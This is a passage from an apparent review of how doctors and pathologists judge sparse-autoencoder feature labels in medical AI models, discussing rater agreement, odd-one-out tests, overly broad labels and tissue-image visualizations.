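The biggest problem is that top-activating examples, as usual, don't show whether a label is too broad. If the ten stays that activate a feature most strongly all involve ventilated patients, the label "Mechanical Ventilation with Respiratory Failure" will look accurate, even if the feature is inactive for most other ventilated patients.

The study also didn't have the doctors rate wrong labels for comparison. The real labels' average of 4.2 would be fairly impressive if labels taken from different but related features had averaged 2, but it would mean almost nothing if those labels had averaged 3.9. Wrong labels might also have scored high, because a language model that summarizes ten patient records will usually produce something that fits them, and both the model and the doctors saw the odds ratio, which indicated whether the patients were likely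 to be very sick. The doctors also read the label alongside the evidence, and people tend to judge in favor of an answer they have already seen.

An experiment by Yeo and colleagues shows how a fluent label can fail to describe its feature. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder, without the variables and time windows, and had a language model label its features from the full records of the patients who activated them most. For one patient who died, the ten strongest features were active on every patient in the data. Yet their labels included "stable vital signs", "tachycardia with hemodynamic instability" and "hypotension requiring vasopressors", which can't all describe the same patient. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the labels described whatever the top patients had in common and call them unfalsifiable. No doctor rated these labels. Having doctors rate them would be a natural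 control, since each label probably looked reasonable beside the patients it came from.

Even a label that passes a stricter test can belong to a feature that reveals little about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on language models but kept some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. When an AI model tested how well labels matched the features' activity, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model itself and often got scores similar to those for the trained model, although the randomized models' features tended to respond to only one or a few words. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) makes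 the general point that scoring an explanation measures the explanation's quality, not whether the feature is genuine.

Yeo and colleagues have better evidence that their features are genuine. When they retrained the whole system from a different random start, 77% of matched features shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% for random matches. Switching off the features ranked as most important also changed the model's predictions more than switching off features in random order. Neither result depends on the labels, so they don't show whether the labels are accurate.

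Politeness alone probably doesn't explain the high scores, because doctors readily reject machine-written labels when they can check them. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists reviewed findings that language models had suggested for 1,000 chest X-rays. For 619 of the X-rays, most of their votes were "disagree". The radiologists could check each finding against the X-ray itself, while the intensive-care doctors could check a label against ten patients but not against the rest of the feature's behavior.

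### Comparing whole explanations

The same four doctors also judged explanations of individual predictions. For each of 50 patients, they read two short explanations written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. One was based on the five most important features and their labels, and the other on the 75 individual measurements that mattered most according to integrated gradients, an established method for scoring inputs. Without knowing which was which, the doctors chose the explanation that better identified clinical concepts and the one that would be more useful for deciding what to do next. They then saw the source material and chose the explanation that represented its source more faithfully.

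On clinical concepts, a majority of the doctors preferred the feature-based explanation for 39 patients and the other explanation for 4, with 7 ties. The result was 23 to 9 on usefulness, with 18 ties, and 4 to 4 on faithfulness, with 42 ties. Yet agreement among the doctors was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.04 for concepts, 0.18 for usefulness and −0.06 for faithfulness.

Yeo and colleagues attribute this partly to ties, which the doctors used very differently. On faithfulness, one doctor called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none. They point out that when two doctors both picked a winner on concepts, they picked the same one 68% of the time. But every doctor preferred the feature-based explanations overall, so two doctors choosing independently would have matched about 64% of the time. The doctors' overall preference is still useful for comparing the two methods, but it doesn't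 show which patients the feature-based explanation was better for.

Much of that preference may come from the labels. Yeo and colleagues tested this by having an AI judge, GPT-4o, answer the question about clinical concepts for the same 50 patients under different conditions.

| Comparison | Feature-based explanation won | Measurement-based explanation won | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with their labels | 33 | 15 | 2 |
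| Features without labels | 24 | 23 | 3 |
| Features with summary statistics instead of labels | 31 | 19 | 0 |
| Features with labels, against measurements that a language model had first grouped into concepts | 11 | 39 | 0 |

Removing the labels eliminated the advantage, and adding machine-written concepts to the competing explanations reversed it. The question partly accounts for this, since an explanation that starts with clinical names has an advantage at identifying clinical concepts. The doctors might have reacted to these changes differently from GPT-4o, whose choices for individual patients matched theirs no better than chance. But if labels make an explanation persuasive, a wrong label could make a wrong explanation persuasive too.

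### Two raters who agreed

Agreement can be much higher. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that describes what activates a feature of a language model, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature is active on text about tourism and makes the model more likely to name destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Two researchers independently scored 40 features from 1 to 5 on how plausible the proposed connection was. Their weighted kappa was 0.84, using the same quadratic weights as the intensive-care study.

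Both samples are small, but the gap between 0.84 and even the best-matched pair of doctors (0.47) is probably too large to be luck. The way the researchers chose the features could explain a lot of it. Liu and colleagues deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores from their automated judge, whereas most of the labels that the doctors saw were at least decent. When raters have similar averages and spreads, quadratic-weighted kappa is approximately

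$$\kappa_w \approx \frac{V_{\text{labels}}}{V_{\text{labels}} + V_{\text{noise}}}$$

where *V*<sub>labels</sub> is the variance in scores that comes from real differences between labels, and *V*<sub>noise</sub> is the variance that comes from raters' scatter. The doctors' scores had an average variance of about 0.85. If a typical pair had a kappa of 0.3, roughly 0.25 of this came from the labels and 0.6 from noise. Labels whose quality was spread evenly from 1 to 5 would have a variance of 2, and the same noisy doctors would then reach a kappa of about 0.77. This is likely an overestimate, because scores near the top of a scale have less room to scatter than scores in the middle. Still, the doctors may not have been much worse at rating than the kappas suggest at first sight.

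But raw disagreement was also higher among the doctors. The two researchers disagreed about whether a feature deserved at least a 4 in 7.5% of cases, compared with between 19% and 31% for an average pair of doctors, based on the published counts. Sampling could explain some of this difference too, since a sample with many clearly good and clearly bad features has fewer borderline ones.

Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. The same two researchers sorted the same 40 features by whether the two ends of the connection had the same meaning, related meanings or no established link. They agreed on 70%, with an unweighted kappa of 0.58. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a similar range within one annotation project. Kappa was 0.96 for whether an answer was correct, 0.80 for the quality of a description, and 0.46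 for whether a proposed experiment would fully test a hypothesis. Liu and colleagues' raters also scored how well each description fitted the text that activated the feature, the task closest to what the doctors did, but the paper doesn't report their agreement on it.

The raters also had different backgrounds. Both of Liu and colleagues' raters were co-authors with experience interpreting features. They couldn't see each other's scores or the automated ones, but they had presumably discussed at length what a good connection looks like, which would reduce random disagreement between them but not any bias they shared. The doctors knew far more medicine, but there is no sign that they had practiced rating features or discussed how to use the scale.

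Finally, features of everyday language may be easier to judge. In *C²R* (2026), three people with high-school-level English predicted when 30 features of the same language model would be active, and their predictions matched an AI judge's 97.3% of the time. A list of words takes seconds to read, while ten intensive-care stays, each with several variables measured at irregular times, take much longer and give two careful doctors more chances to notice different things.

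## Doctors predicting what will activate a feature

Researchers could not check whether the intensive-care doctors' ratings were right. When experts instead predict which examples activate a feature, researchers can check each answer against the model. Two groups have tested medically trained people this way. The experts usually scored well above chance, and they did very well on features selected for having good labels, but neither group's tests were hard enough to reveal labels that are too broad.

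### Finding the odd one out

The early result comes from *DILA* by Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), who also wrote *Beyond Label Attention*. They split the activity of a model that assigns billing codes to hospital notes into features, 6,088 of which were active on their notes. To find out which features made sense, they first planned to use a language model to judge whether each feature's strongest examples shared a medical theme. The language model's answer was always yes, however loose the connection, so they switched to the odd-one-out test.

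The rater sees five snippets from hospital notes, the four that activate a feature most strongly and a random one, and has to pick out the random one. Feature 1,871, for example, activates strongly on "subdural hematoma" (bleeding around the brain), "fell from standing" and "left hip fracture". A doctor would quickly see that these all fit a patient who has had a fall, so an unrelated snippet would stand out.

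A physician and a medical scientist trainee each made these predictions for 100 randomly chosen features. For comparison, they also made them for "dense" units, which come from an older model that had not been split into features, and for sets of five random snippets. OpenBioLLM, a medical version of the language model Llama 3, took the same tests.

A rater who guesses will be right a fifth of the time, so the raw scores overstate how many features the rater understood. If a rater recognizes a share *k* of the features and guesses blindly on the rest, the expected score *s* is

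$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{5}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s - 0.2}{0.8}$$

The table shows the raw scores, with *k* in parentheses.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 0.67 (59%) | 0.69 (61%) | 0.59 (49%) |
| Dense units | 0.43 (29%) | 0.42 (28%) | 0.34 (18%) |
| Random snippets | 0.23 (4%) | 0.19 (−1%) | 0.27 (9%) |

The experts recognized a pattern in about 60% of the sparse features, give or take 12 percentage points. For the other 40%, they couldn't tell the feature's strongest examples from a random snippet, so any label they wrote would have been little better than a guess. Some of these failures had causes other than the features themselves. Hospital notes are full of shorthand, and the physician had trouble recalling what "rtr" stood for in one set. Some features also had very few activating snippets in the notes.

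The 60% may be somewhat high. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu and colleagues ran the same test on features from two other sparse autoencoders, and the experts scored 0.49 and 0.56 (36% and 45% after the correction). On features from a random encoder, which had learned nothing from the data, they scored 0.44 (30%). With only 100 features per method, even the gap between 0.56 and 0.44 could be due to chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators also found patterns in random directions of BERT, so a test without a random baseline can make features look more meaningful than they are.

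### Experts against a language model

The experts beat OpenBioLLM by 8 to 10 points on the sparse features in *DILA*. Two measures that Wu and colleagues published of how similar the experts' results were to the model's imply that an expert and OpenBioLLM both succeeded on about 48 of the 100 features, the expert alone on about 20, and OpenBioLLM alone on about 11. A split of 20 to 11 could be due to chance, so the test doesn't establish that the experts were better.

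The human raters could sometimes connect snippets that shared no vocabulary. In one set, one snippet included the word "banding" and another mentioned massive blood loss. The two are related because doctors put rubber bands around swollen veins in the gullet to stop them from bleeding. The human rater correctly identified the odd one out, while OpenBioLLM wrongly chose the snippet about blood loss.

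The comparison also used OpenBioLLM, a model from 2024, and current language models know much more medicine. Experts would probably have a smaller lead today, or none.

### Approving a summary is easier than passing the test

OpenBioLLM then wrote a summary of at most eight words for each feature where it had found the odd one out, producing 59 summaries for sparse features and 34 for dense units. The two experts read each summary beside its snippets, said whether they agreed with it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

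The experts agreed with 83% and 92% of the summaries for sparse features, with average confidence of 3.85 and 3.80. These high figures are less impressive because the results for dense units were also high. The experts agreed with 79% and 82% of those summaries, with average confidence of 3.79 and 3.44.

By the guessing formula, OpenBioLLM should have found about half of the 34 dense odd ones out by luck, compared with about 10 of the 59 sparse ones. Many of the dense units therefore had no theme that it could recognize, yet the experts approved their summaries almost as often as those of the sparse units. A vague enough summary will fit nearly any four hospital snippets. The snippets behind the rejected dense summaries had so little in common that Wu and colleagues suspected many of these units had passed by chance.

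The experts caught errors in the summaries. They rejected "knee amputation" because the snippets were about amputations above the knee, which is a different operation from one below it, and they rejected a summary that attributed a stroke to a heart drug because such a link is unlikely. In another case, OpenBioLLM had interpreted the unexplained letters "ig ris" as insulin injections. Most of the rejected summaries for sparse features were too vague rather than unrelated to the snippets.

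### Predicting from a written label

The odd-one-out test measures whether a feature is recognizable, not whether its label is right, because raters never see the label. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), of the French health-technology company Doctolib, tested labels directly in *Explanations that Transfer*. They studied the kind of model that runs a medical search engine. Such a model turns every question and document into a list of numbers, then returns the documents whose lists are most similar to the question's. Their sparse autoencoder rewrote each list using 64 active features out of 3,072. MedGemma, a small medical language model from Google, labeled each feature from the documents and questions that activated it most, plus two documents that didn't.

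Five medical experts read the labels of 30 features, each paired with a passage that activated the feature in half of the cases. They rated each passage from 1 (the feature is definitely not active) to 4 (it definitely is). Their average ratings classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly and had a correlation of 0.81 with the features' actual activity. The area under the curve was 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen active passage had a higher average rating than a randomly chosen inactive one about 92% of the time.

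With only 30 passages, a score of 27 correct is compatible with a true success rate of about 74% to 97%. All three errors were active passages that the experts thought were inactive. They therefore caught 12 of the 15 active passages, and their true detection rate could be as low as 55%. They raised no false alarms on the 15 inactive passages, but their true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%.

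Even a low false-alarm rate can make most predicted activations wrong, because features are rarely active. The average feature in this model is active on about 2% of texts. Suppose a reader using a label correctly flags 80% of those texts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 1,000 texts, the reader would correctly flag about 16 and wrongly flag about 49, so roughly three quarters of the predicted activations would be wrong. That share would be much smaller in a test where the feature is active on half the passages, so such a test would not reveal the problem.

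The features were also far from typical. Bouchacourt and Brison drew them at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, out of 2,379 scored automatically. In the automatic test, MedGemma predicted each feature's activity from its label, and the average area under the curve was 0.74. The experts' 0.92 doesn't show that they are better at this than MedGemma, because they were tested only on features from the top 60. There is also little reason to expect them to reach 0.92 on ordinary features.

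Bouchacourt and Brison give only the averaged result, which probably overstates how accurate the individual experts were. If five people are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. A typical expert could therefore have been right on anywhere from about 75% to 90% of the passages, depending on how often the five made the same mistakes.

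The test also left out passages where the feature was weakly active, ranked 21st to 64th in strength. A passage counted as active only if the feature was among its 20 strongest, and as inactive only if the feature didn't activate at all. The weaker cases would probably have been harder to predict. In the automatic test, MedGemma gave an average probability of 0.45 to features among a passage's five strongest and 0.21 to those ranked 16th to 20th.

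### Readers without medical training

Tests on features of general language models show how much the score depends on how easy the wrong answers are to rule out. In *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), lay annotators wrote their own label for each feature and marked which of 15 new texts would activate it. They nearly always matched an AI judge, but this is agreement rather than accuracy, and the task was probably easy. The paper's sample test is for a feature that responds to round shapes. Nine of the 15 texts have nothing to do with shapes, and five mention something round or circular. Only the remaining text, which refers to "the eleventh round" of a racing series, takes any thought.

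People and AI judges also agree closely on other tasks with everyday text. Liu and colleagues' automated judge made the same pass-or-fail decision as one rater on 38 of 40 features and as the other on 37. But on about 31 of 100 medical features, either OpenBioLLM or one of Wu and colleagues' experts succeeded while the other failed. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, and OpenBioLLM was a weaker model, but results from everyday text may not carry over to medicine.

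*SAEExplainer* describes a harder test. Three annotators read a feature's label and two similar texts, only one of which activated the feature, and picked the one they thought had activated it. Each annotator judged 50 features, so guessing would get about 25 right.

| Source of the labels | Average score out of 50 | After correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia (a public library of features), default labels | 31.0 | 24% |
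| Neuronpedia, written by GPT-5 | 37.3 | 49% |
| Neuronpedia, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7 | 63% |
| A model trained to write labels that activate the feature | 43.7 | 75% |

The readers were the same throughout, so the differences come mostly from the labels. The medical experts got 27 out of 30 right, or 80% after the same correction, which is about as good as the best row. But their features were specially selected, and if their inactive passages were random, the wrong answers were also easier to rule out. Medical knowledge helps a doctor understand a label and a passage, but it can't supply information the label leaves out.

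### Labels that pass and still mislead

Random inactive examples rarely show that a label is too broad. For example, the label "heart disease" would seem accurate for a feature that is active only on atrial fibrillation, unless some of the inactive passages were about other heart conditions.

Some researchers now choose harder examples for automated tests. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores labels separately on random texts that don't activate the feature and on texts that don't activate it but do activate a similar one. In the odd-one-out test of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), the odd text is drawn from texts that activate other features. The medical studies could also have used harder examples, though the experts would have needed more time to judge them.

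A feature can also have exceptions that no one would sensibly include in its label. Jin and colleagues describe a problem called absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. A feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" and "small" because those words have features of their own. A medical feature for pneumonia could likewise fail to activate on one common type of pneumonia. A test with one passage per feature would almost certainly miss this.

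Labels can also be too narrow. One feature in Bouchacourt and Brison's model is labeled "venous thromboembolism prevention", which means preventing blood clots in veins. It was active on a question about preventing aneurysms and on the search engine's second-ranked result for that question, a paper arguing that Alzheimer's disease is preventable. The feature seems to respond to prevention in general. A doctor who trusted the label would have expected the feature to be inactive on both texts and would have had trouble explaining why the search returned a paper on Alzheimer's. In all three of their errors, the experts likewise expected an active feature to be inactive.

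The Alzheimer's paper came from a different collection of texts than the one used to write the labels, and labels generally did worse on new collections. MedGemma's average area under the curve fell from 0.74 on the original collection to between 0.62 and 0.68 on five others.

Tests on inputs also don't measure a feature's effects on the model's output, as with MAIRA-2's telephone feature. *SAEExplainer* reports separate scores for how well labels describe inputs and effects at different depths of Google's Gemma-2-9b. In the later layers, the input score stayed above 80%, while the effect score fell to its lowest point.

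Wu and colleagues also tested whether their medical experts could identify a feature's effects. For each of 100 features in *DILA*, the experts read the summary and the snippets, then chose which of two sets of billing codes the model associated with the feature. They were right 73% and 69% of the time, or 46% and 38% after correcting for guessing. Their confidence averaged 3.41 and 2.87 out of 4, lower than when they judged summaries.

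Many of the experts' mistakes involved features that were easy to understand. They expected codes that made medical sense, but the model had learned a different connection. Wu and colleagues also found a link in the same model between ovarian cancer and the code for athlete's foot. An auditor would want to know about links like these, and a good label makes them easier to notice when someone also looks at the codes.

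Fixing the model's mistakes is harder. The model often wrongly assigned a code for injecting drugs that prevent blood clots, and one of the features that contributed to this error was about chromosome disorders. When Wu and colleagues removed the inappropriate links between features and that code, the code's false positives fell from 164 to 158 and its false negatives rose from 66 to 68.

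## Pathologists judging features of tissue-image models

The experts in those tests read text. For a model that analyzes images, researchers can show experts either the real images that activate a feature or artificial images generated from the model. Two 2026 studies of the same model, UNI, made different choices. Pathologists approved nearly everything they saw in the study that used real images. They often disagreed in the study that used artificial images, partly because of the images and partly because they had a harder question to answer.

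UNI turns a small square of a tissue slide, called a patch, into a list of 1,024 numbers, which other programs use for tasks such as finding tumors. A typical patch is about a tenth of a millimeter wide, so a pathologist judging patches sees far less than on a whole slide.

### Does this panel show one concept?

In *Histoscope*, Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool for inspecting UNI's features and had two pathologists test it. The tool's autoencoder, released as *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*, has 49,152 features and keeps the 250 most active for each patch of colorectal tissue.

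To measure how selective a feature is for a diagnostic class, the tool ranks the patches by how active the feature is and computes the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every patch of that class ranks above all the others. A feature that is selective for one class apparently counts as monosemantic. Otherwise it counts as polysemantic, meaning that it mixes several concepts.

The pathologists judged whether each feature's panel of patches showed a single concept. The study was blinded, so they presumably didn't know how the tool had classified the features. They agreed that all 50 features classified as monosemantic showed a single concept. They also judged that 32 of the 38 features classified as polysemantic did, mostly because these features responded to a tissue pattern that occurs in several diagnostic classes.

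The tool's rule classified 38 features as mixed, but the pathologists judged only 6 of them to be mixed. The other 32 look like the rule's errors rather than the pathologists'. For example, a feature for mucus could be active on several diagnoses, and a pathologist would still see one concept.

The best evidence that the pathologists looked critically is that all six features they rejected came from the "polysemantic" group. If they had rejected six of the 88 features at random, this would have happened only about once in 200 tries.

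The approvals are harder to interpret without knowing how often the pathologists would have approved a panel with no real feature behind it. Patches of colorectal tissue have a lot in common, so the patches that are most active in a random direction of UNI may look alike, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found for sentences in BERT. If pathologists would approve 80% of panels from random directions, approving 93% of the real ones would be weak evidence for the features. Having the pathologists judge a few dozen random panels would have provided an estimate of this rate with little extra work.

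Approving a panel also doesn't identify the concept it shows. Two pathologists can agree that a panel shows a single concept while having different concepts in mind, or one as broad as "glands".

Hossain and colleagues also report that the pathologists judged 82% of panels monosemantic overall. The two counts don't explain this figure, since 50 and 32 add up to 82 of 88 features, or 93%. At least two explanations are possible, and they have very different implications:

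- There may have been 100 panels, with 12 that belonged to neither group and that the pathologists never approved. If those 12 were decoys made of unrelated patches, the pathologists caught every one, and their approval of the others would mean a lot.
- The 82% may be a share of individual votes. If a feature counted as confirmed when at least one pathologist approved it, the two pathologists disagreed on about 20 of the 88 features, for a kappa of about 0.24.

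The abstract gives no figure for agreement between the pathologists that would settle this, and the released autoencoder doesn't include their answers. Even a high rate of agreement would need careful interpretation, because nearly all the answers were yes.

### Turning model activity back into pictures

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked four pathologists, one of them board-certified, to classify real patches and two kinds of artificial images.

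The researchers first added one layer to UNI that turns its numbers into a score for each class. They trained only this layer. One version scored nine types of colorectal tissue, including fat, mucus, smooth muscle and tumor. Three others scored different sets of cancers.

A class visualization is an image that gets the highest possible score for one class. To make one for fat, the researchers did the following:

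1. They started with an image of random noise.
2. They calculated how small changes to the image would affect the score for fat.
3. They changed the image slightly in the direction that raised the score.
4. They repeated the second and third steps 8,192 times.

If *s<sub>c</sub>*(*I*) is the score that image *I* gets for class *c*, the procedure searches for

$$I^* = \arg\max_I \; s_c(I)$$

The resulting images exaggerate whatever raises the score. The images for fat show large empty bubbles with thin walls, roughly how fat looks on a real slide. The images for lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) show small, densely packed nuclei.

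An activation atlas is a map of many images that covers the model's activity more broadly. The researchers built each one in five steps:

1. They recorded UNI's activity on every training patch, usually at layer 14 of 24.
2. They arranged the patches on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that tries to place similar lists of numbers near each other.
3. They divided the map into a grid, 10 by 10 for tissue types and 20 by 20 for cancers, and averaged the activity of the patches in each cell.
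4. For each cell, they started from random noise again and adjusted an image until the activity it produced matched the average.
5. They placed each finished image in its cell.

With *a*(*I*) for the activity that image *I* produces and *ā* for the cell's average, the fourth step searches for

$$I^* = \arg\min_I \; \lVert a(I) - \bar{a} \rVert^2$$

Atlas images should be closer to real tissue than class visualizations are, because their targets come from real patches. But if a cell contains patches of both muscle and tumor, its average may not match any real tissue. Gustav and colleagues used the most common class among a cell's patches as its reference label, but acknowledged that more than one interpretation could be valid.

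The pathologists' answers are useful evidence about how to display sparse autoencoder features to experts. Neither kind of image shows such a feature, but researchers can generate images for features in similar ways.

### Three reasons the pathologists disagreed

The pathologists worked independently and gave each image one class or marked it as uncertain. For the nine tissue types, Fleiss' kappa was 0.75 on real patches, 0.58 on atlas images and 0.31 on class visualizations. The pathologists and categories were the same each time, so the type of image probably explains most of the drop from 0.75 to 0.31. The lower agreement on atlas images is harder to explain, because atlas cells that mix tissues would cause disagreement however well the images were drawn.

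Class visualizations can be recognizable even when kappa is only 0.31. If the nine types were equally common and the pathologists made independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong answers, each pathologist would have been right about 88% of the time on real patches and 61% on class visualizations, compared with 11% for guessing. Gustav and colleagues likewise describe accuracy on the class visualizations of tissue as moderate to high.

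The errors were concentrated in a few classes. Fat, lymphocytes, normal tissue and tumor stayed recognizable in the artificial images. The pathologists mainly struggled to tell smooth muscle from stroma, the fibrous tissue around a tumor. Both stain pink and contain long, thin cells. The pathologists had little trouble recognizing muscle on real patches, so the artificial images must have lost some of the detail that distinguishes it.

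The second source of disagreement is how fine the categories are. For atlas images of cancers, the study's headline kappas are 0.82 for coarse groups and 0.11 for subtypes. The coarse version merges all adenocarcinomas, which are cancers that arise from gland-forming tissue. The comparison exaggerates the effect of finer categories because the two figures come from atlases of different cancers.

| Cancers in the atlas | Kappa with adenocarcinomas merged | Kappa with every cancer separate |
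|---|---|---|
| Five: colon, rectal, lymphoma, sarcoma, melanoma | 0.82 (4 categories) | 0.59 (5 categories) |
| Eight: colon, rectal, breast, prostate, two lung cancers, two kidney cancers | 0.30 (4 categories) | – |
| All eleven of the above | 0.37 (7 categories) | 0.11 (11 categories) |

For the same set of cancers, separating the adenocarcinomas lowered kappa by 0.23 or 0.26, about a third of the overall difference of 0.71. The rest comes from which cancers were in the atlas.

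The five-cancer atlas differed only in making colon and rectal cancer separate categories. The two look very similar under a microscope, and doctors distinguish them mainly by where the tumor is, which a patch can't show. The model also seems to have had trouble telling them apart. Its accuracy on real patches of the five cancers was 82%. If the cancers were equally common, a classifier that always recognized the other three and guessed randomly between colon and rectal cancer would reach 80%. Disagreement over these two categories is weak evidence about the pathologists' reliability, because the images probably didn't contain the information needed to distinguish them.

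Overlap between diseases also affects agreement, even when the number of categories stays the same. For both the five-cancer and the eight-cancer atlas, the researchers generated the images in the same way and the pathologists chose among four coarse categories. Kappa was 0.82 for the five-cancer atlas and 0.30 for the eight-cancer atlas. The five-cancer atlas included lymphoma, sarcoma, melanoma and adenocarcinoma, which develop from different kinds of cells and often look different. The eight-cancer atlas contained only carcinomas (cancers of the tissue that lines organs and forms glands), which have more in common. Part of the gap may be statistical, since five of those eight cancers were adenocarcinomas and kappa is lower when one answer dominates.

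Gustav and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity comes from the diseases rather than the artificial images, because the pathologists also agreed less on real patches of cancers that overlapped in the atlas. This explanation is convincing for colon and rectal cancer but incomplete for the others. The model classified real patches from the eleven cancers with 86% accuracy, so the patches must contain information that separates most of them. That information could be a subtle property of the tissue or something incidental, such as how a hospital stained its slides, but the pathologists couldn't recover much of it from the atlas. If a feature distinguishes two cancers by information that pathologists can't see, their labels for it will be unreliable however carefully they work.

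The kappa of 0.11 also depends on how the analysts treated unsure answers. Krippendorff's alpha for the same atlas was 0.24, while for the other atlases the two statistics were within 0.03 of each other. The gap is probably larger here because the pathologists marked more images as uncertain when they had eleven cancers to choose from, and the two statistics handle missing answers differently. An expert's "I can't tell" is useful information about a feature, so those answers would be worth reporting separately.

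The researchers also calculated labels directly from the model, by estimating how much each atlas cell's activity contributed to each class's score. For tissue types, these labels matched the pathologists' answers about as well as those answers matched one another. Both kinds of agreement fell as the categories became finer. But when a suitable list of classes exists, researchers can use this method to check an expert's label against the model without a second expert.

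On real patches, a kappa of 0.75 implies that two pathologists would give the same patch different names about a fifth of the time, if the nine types are equally common. The same two pathologists might still agree every time on whether a panel shows one concept, so the approvals in the Histoscope study don't measure how well pathologists agree on names. Naming should be easier for a panel than for a single patch, because a panel contains several patches, but a yes-or-no question can't show how much easier.

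### How other studies used their experts

Other studies of medical image models give less information about their experts' judgments. In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues split the activity of a model for blood-cell images into 49,152 features. One specialist in the appearance of blood cells, with about 15 years of experience, reviewed 50 of them and noted whether each represented a meaningful concept. The researchers say the review confirmed that the features captured relevant properties of cells, but they don't say how many passed. They drew the 50 from the roughly 2,900 features with the highest average activity, so the result wouldn't apply to the full set even if all 50 had passed.

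In a second test in the same study, Dasdelen and colleagues compared patients with two genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukemia and picked the 50 features that most distinguished each subtype from the other. Experts judged whether each feature showed something specific to the disease that a specialist would recognize. They said yes to 32 of 50 features for one subtype and 10 of 50 for the other.

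This result is more informative than near-universal approval, because it shows that experts will reject most of a set of features when the question gives them reason to. A rejection is harder to interpret, because the feature may have differed between the two groups of patients by chance, or it may respond to a real sign of the disease that specialists haven't learned to look for. Finding such signs is one of the main reasons to study these models, but expert review is poorly suited to detecting them.

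In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) had two board-certified pathologists label model features using real and artificial images. Their system, PICASSO, splits the activity of a tissue model called Virchow2 into 40,960 features, about 10,000 of which are active on more than 0.1% of image patches. The pathologists looked at the patches that activated a feature most strongly and described the dominant pattern in standard terms. For subtler features, they also viewed artificial images in which the researchers gradually turned the feature up while holding the others constant.

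The series could reveal differences between features that the real patches did not show. Two features that helped predict a mutation in lung cancer both seemed to respond to "hobnailing", in which tumor cells bulge into the open space of a gland. Increasing the first feature added more tumor and more of the surrounding stroma to the images. Increasing the second mainly changed the lining of the glands, where the cells became longer and darker. A pathologist who saw only the real patches could easily have given both features the same label.

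That seems to have happened elsewhere in the study. In an overview of 14 cancer types, "tumor with fibrosis", "glandular tumor" and "tumor in cribriform pattern" (full of small holes, like a sieve) each appear twice among 15 labels, apparently for different features. All of these labels may be correct, but someone searching for "glandular tumor" couldn't tell how the two features differ.

The artificial images in the PICASSO study come from a second model, trained on the same collection of patches to generate realistic tissue. If two patterns usually occur together in real tissue, this model may generate both when only one belongs to the feature, which could mislead pathologists. Gustav and colleagues avoided such a model, which probably made their images less realistic and harder to classify. Nobody has yet shown the same pathologists both kinds of artificial images for the same features,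 so it isn't clear which kind produces more accurate labels.

Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues report that the pathologists confirmed the features were recognizable and clinically meaningful. In their account of the labeling procedure, they describe a close collaboration but don't mention blinding, how many features the pathologists rejected, or how often the pathologists' names for a feature matched. The pathologists also saw the artificial series after giving a feature a preliminary label, and that label may have influenced what they noticed.

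For some labels, the study has stronger evidence than the pathologists' approval. The researchers identified five features that respond to tissue folds, which are accidents of slide preparation. They trained a tumor classifier on data where folds appeared only with normal tissue, and tested it on data where folds appeared with tumors. The classifier detected 99% of tumors in data like its training set but only 61% in the new data. Switching off the fold features raised this to 95% without retraining. If the features had responded to something unrelated to folds, switching them off would probably not have helped.

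Gene activity provides another check on the labels. The researchers describe the feature that mattered most for detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes as responding to tumor cells. This feature was more active where a gene typical of the tissue that lines organs was more active (correlation 0.49). Breast cancers arise from that kind of tissue, so the correlation supports the label. It doesn't establish the exact wording, because many descriptions of tumor tissue would predict the same correlation.

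Researchers at PathAI took a similar approach. *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* reports strong correlations between individual features and counts of particular cell types, such as plasma cells or lymphocytes. Counting cells avoids relying on an expert who might approve whatever looks plausible, but it can only test for the cell types on a fixed list. The researchers say that more work is needed before features are completely monosemantic.

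| Study | Experts | Blinding | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 2 pathologists | Yes | Not in the abstract |
| Gustav and colleagues | 4 pathologists | Worked independently | Reported for real and artificial images |
| Dasdelen and colleagues, 50 sampled features | 1 cell specialist | Not mentioned | Impossible to measure |
| Dasdelen and colleagues, 100 leukemia features | "Experts", number not given | Not mentioned | Not reported |
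| Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues | 2 pathologists | Not mentioned in the labeling procedure | Not mentioned in the labeling procedure |
| *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders* | None mentioned in the abstract | – | – |

Only one study in the table has published agreement figures, and its pathologists classified images from a fixed list rather than naming features. So none of the studies can be used to estimate how often two pathologists would independently give the same feature the same name. The PICASSO researchers came closest to being able to measure this, since they had two pathologists describing features. They would only have needed each pathologist to write down a name before the two discussed it.

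## From pathologists' disagreement to named features in prostate cancer grading

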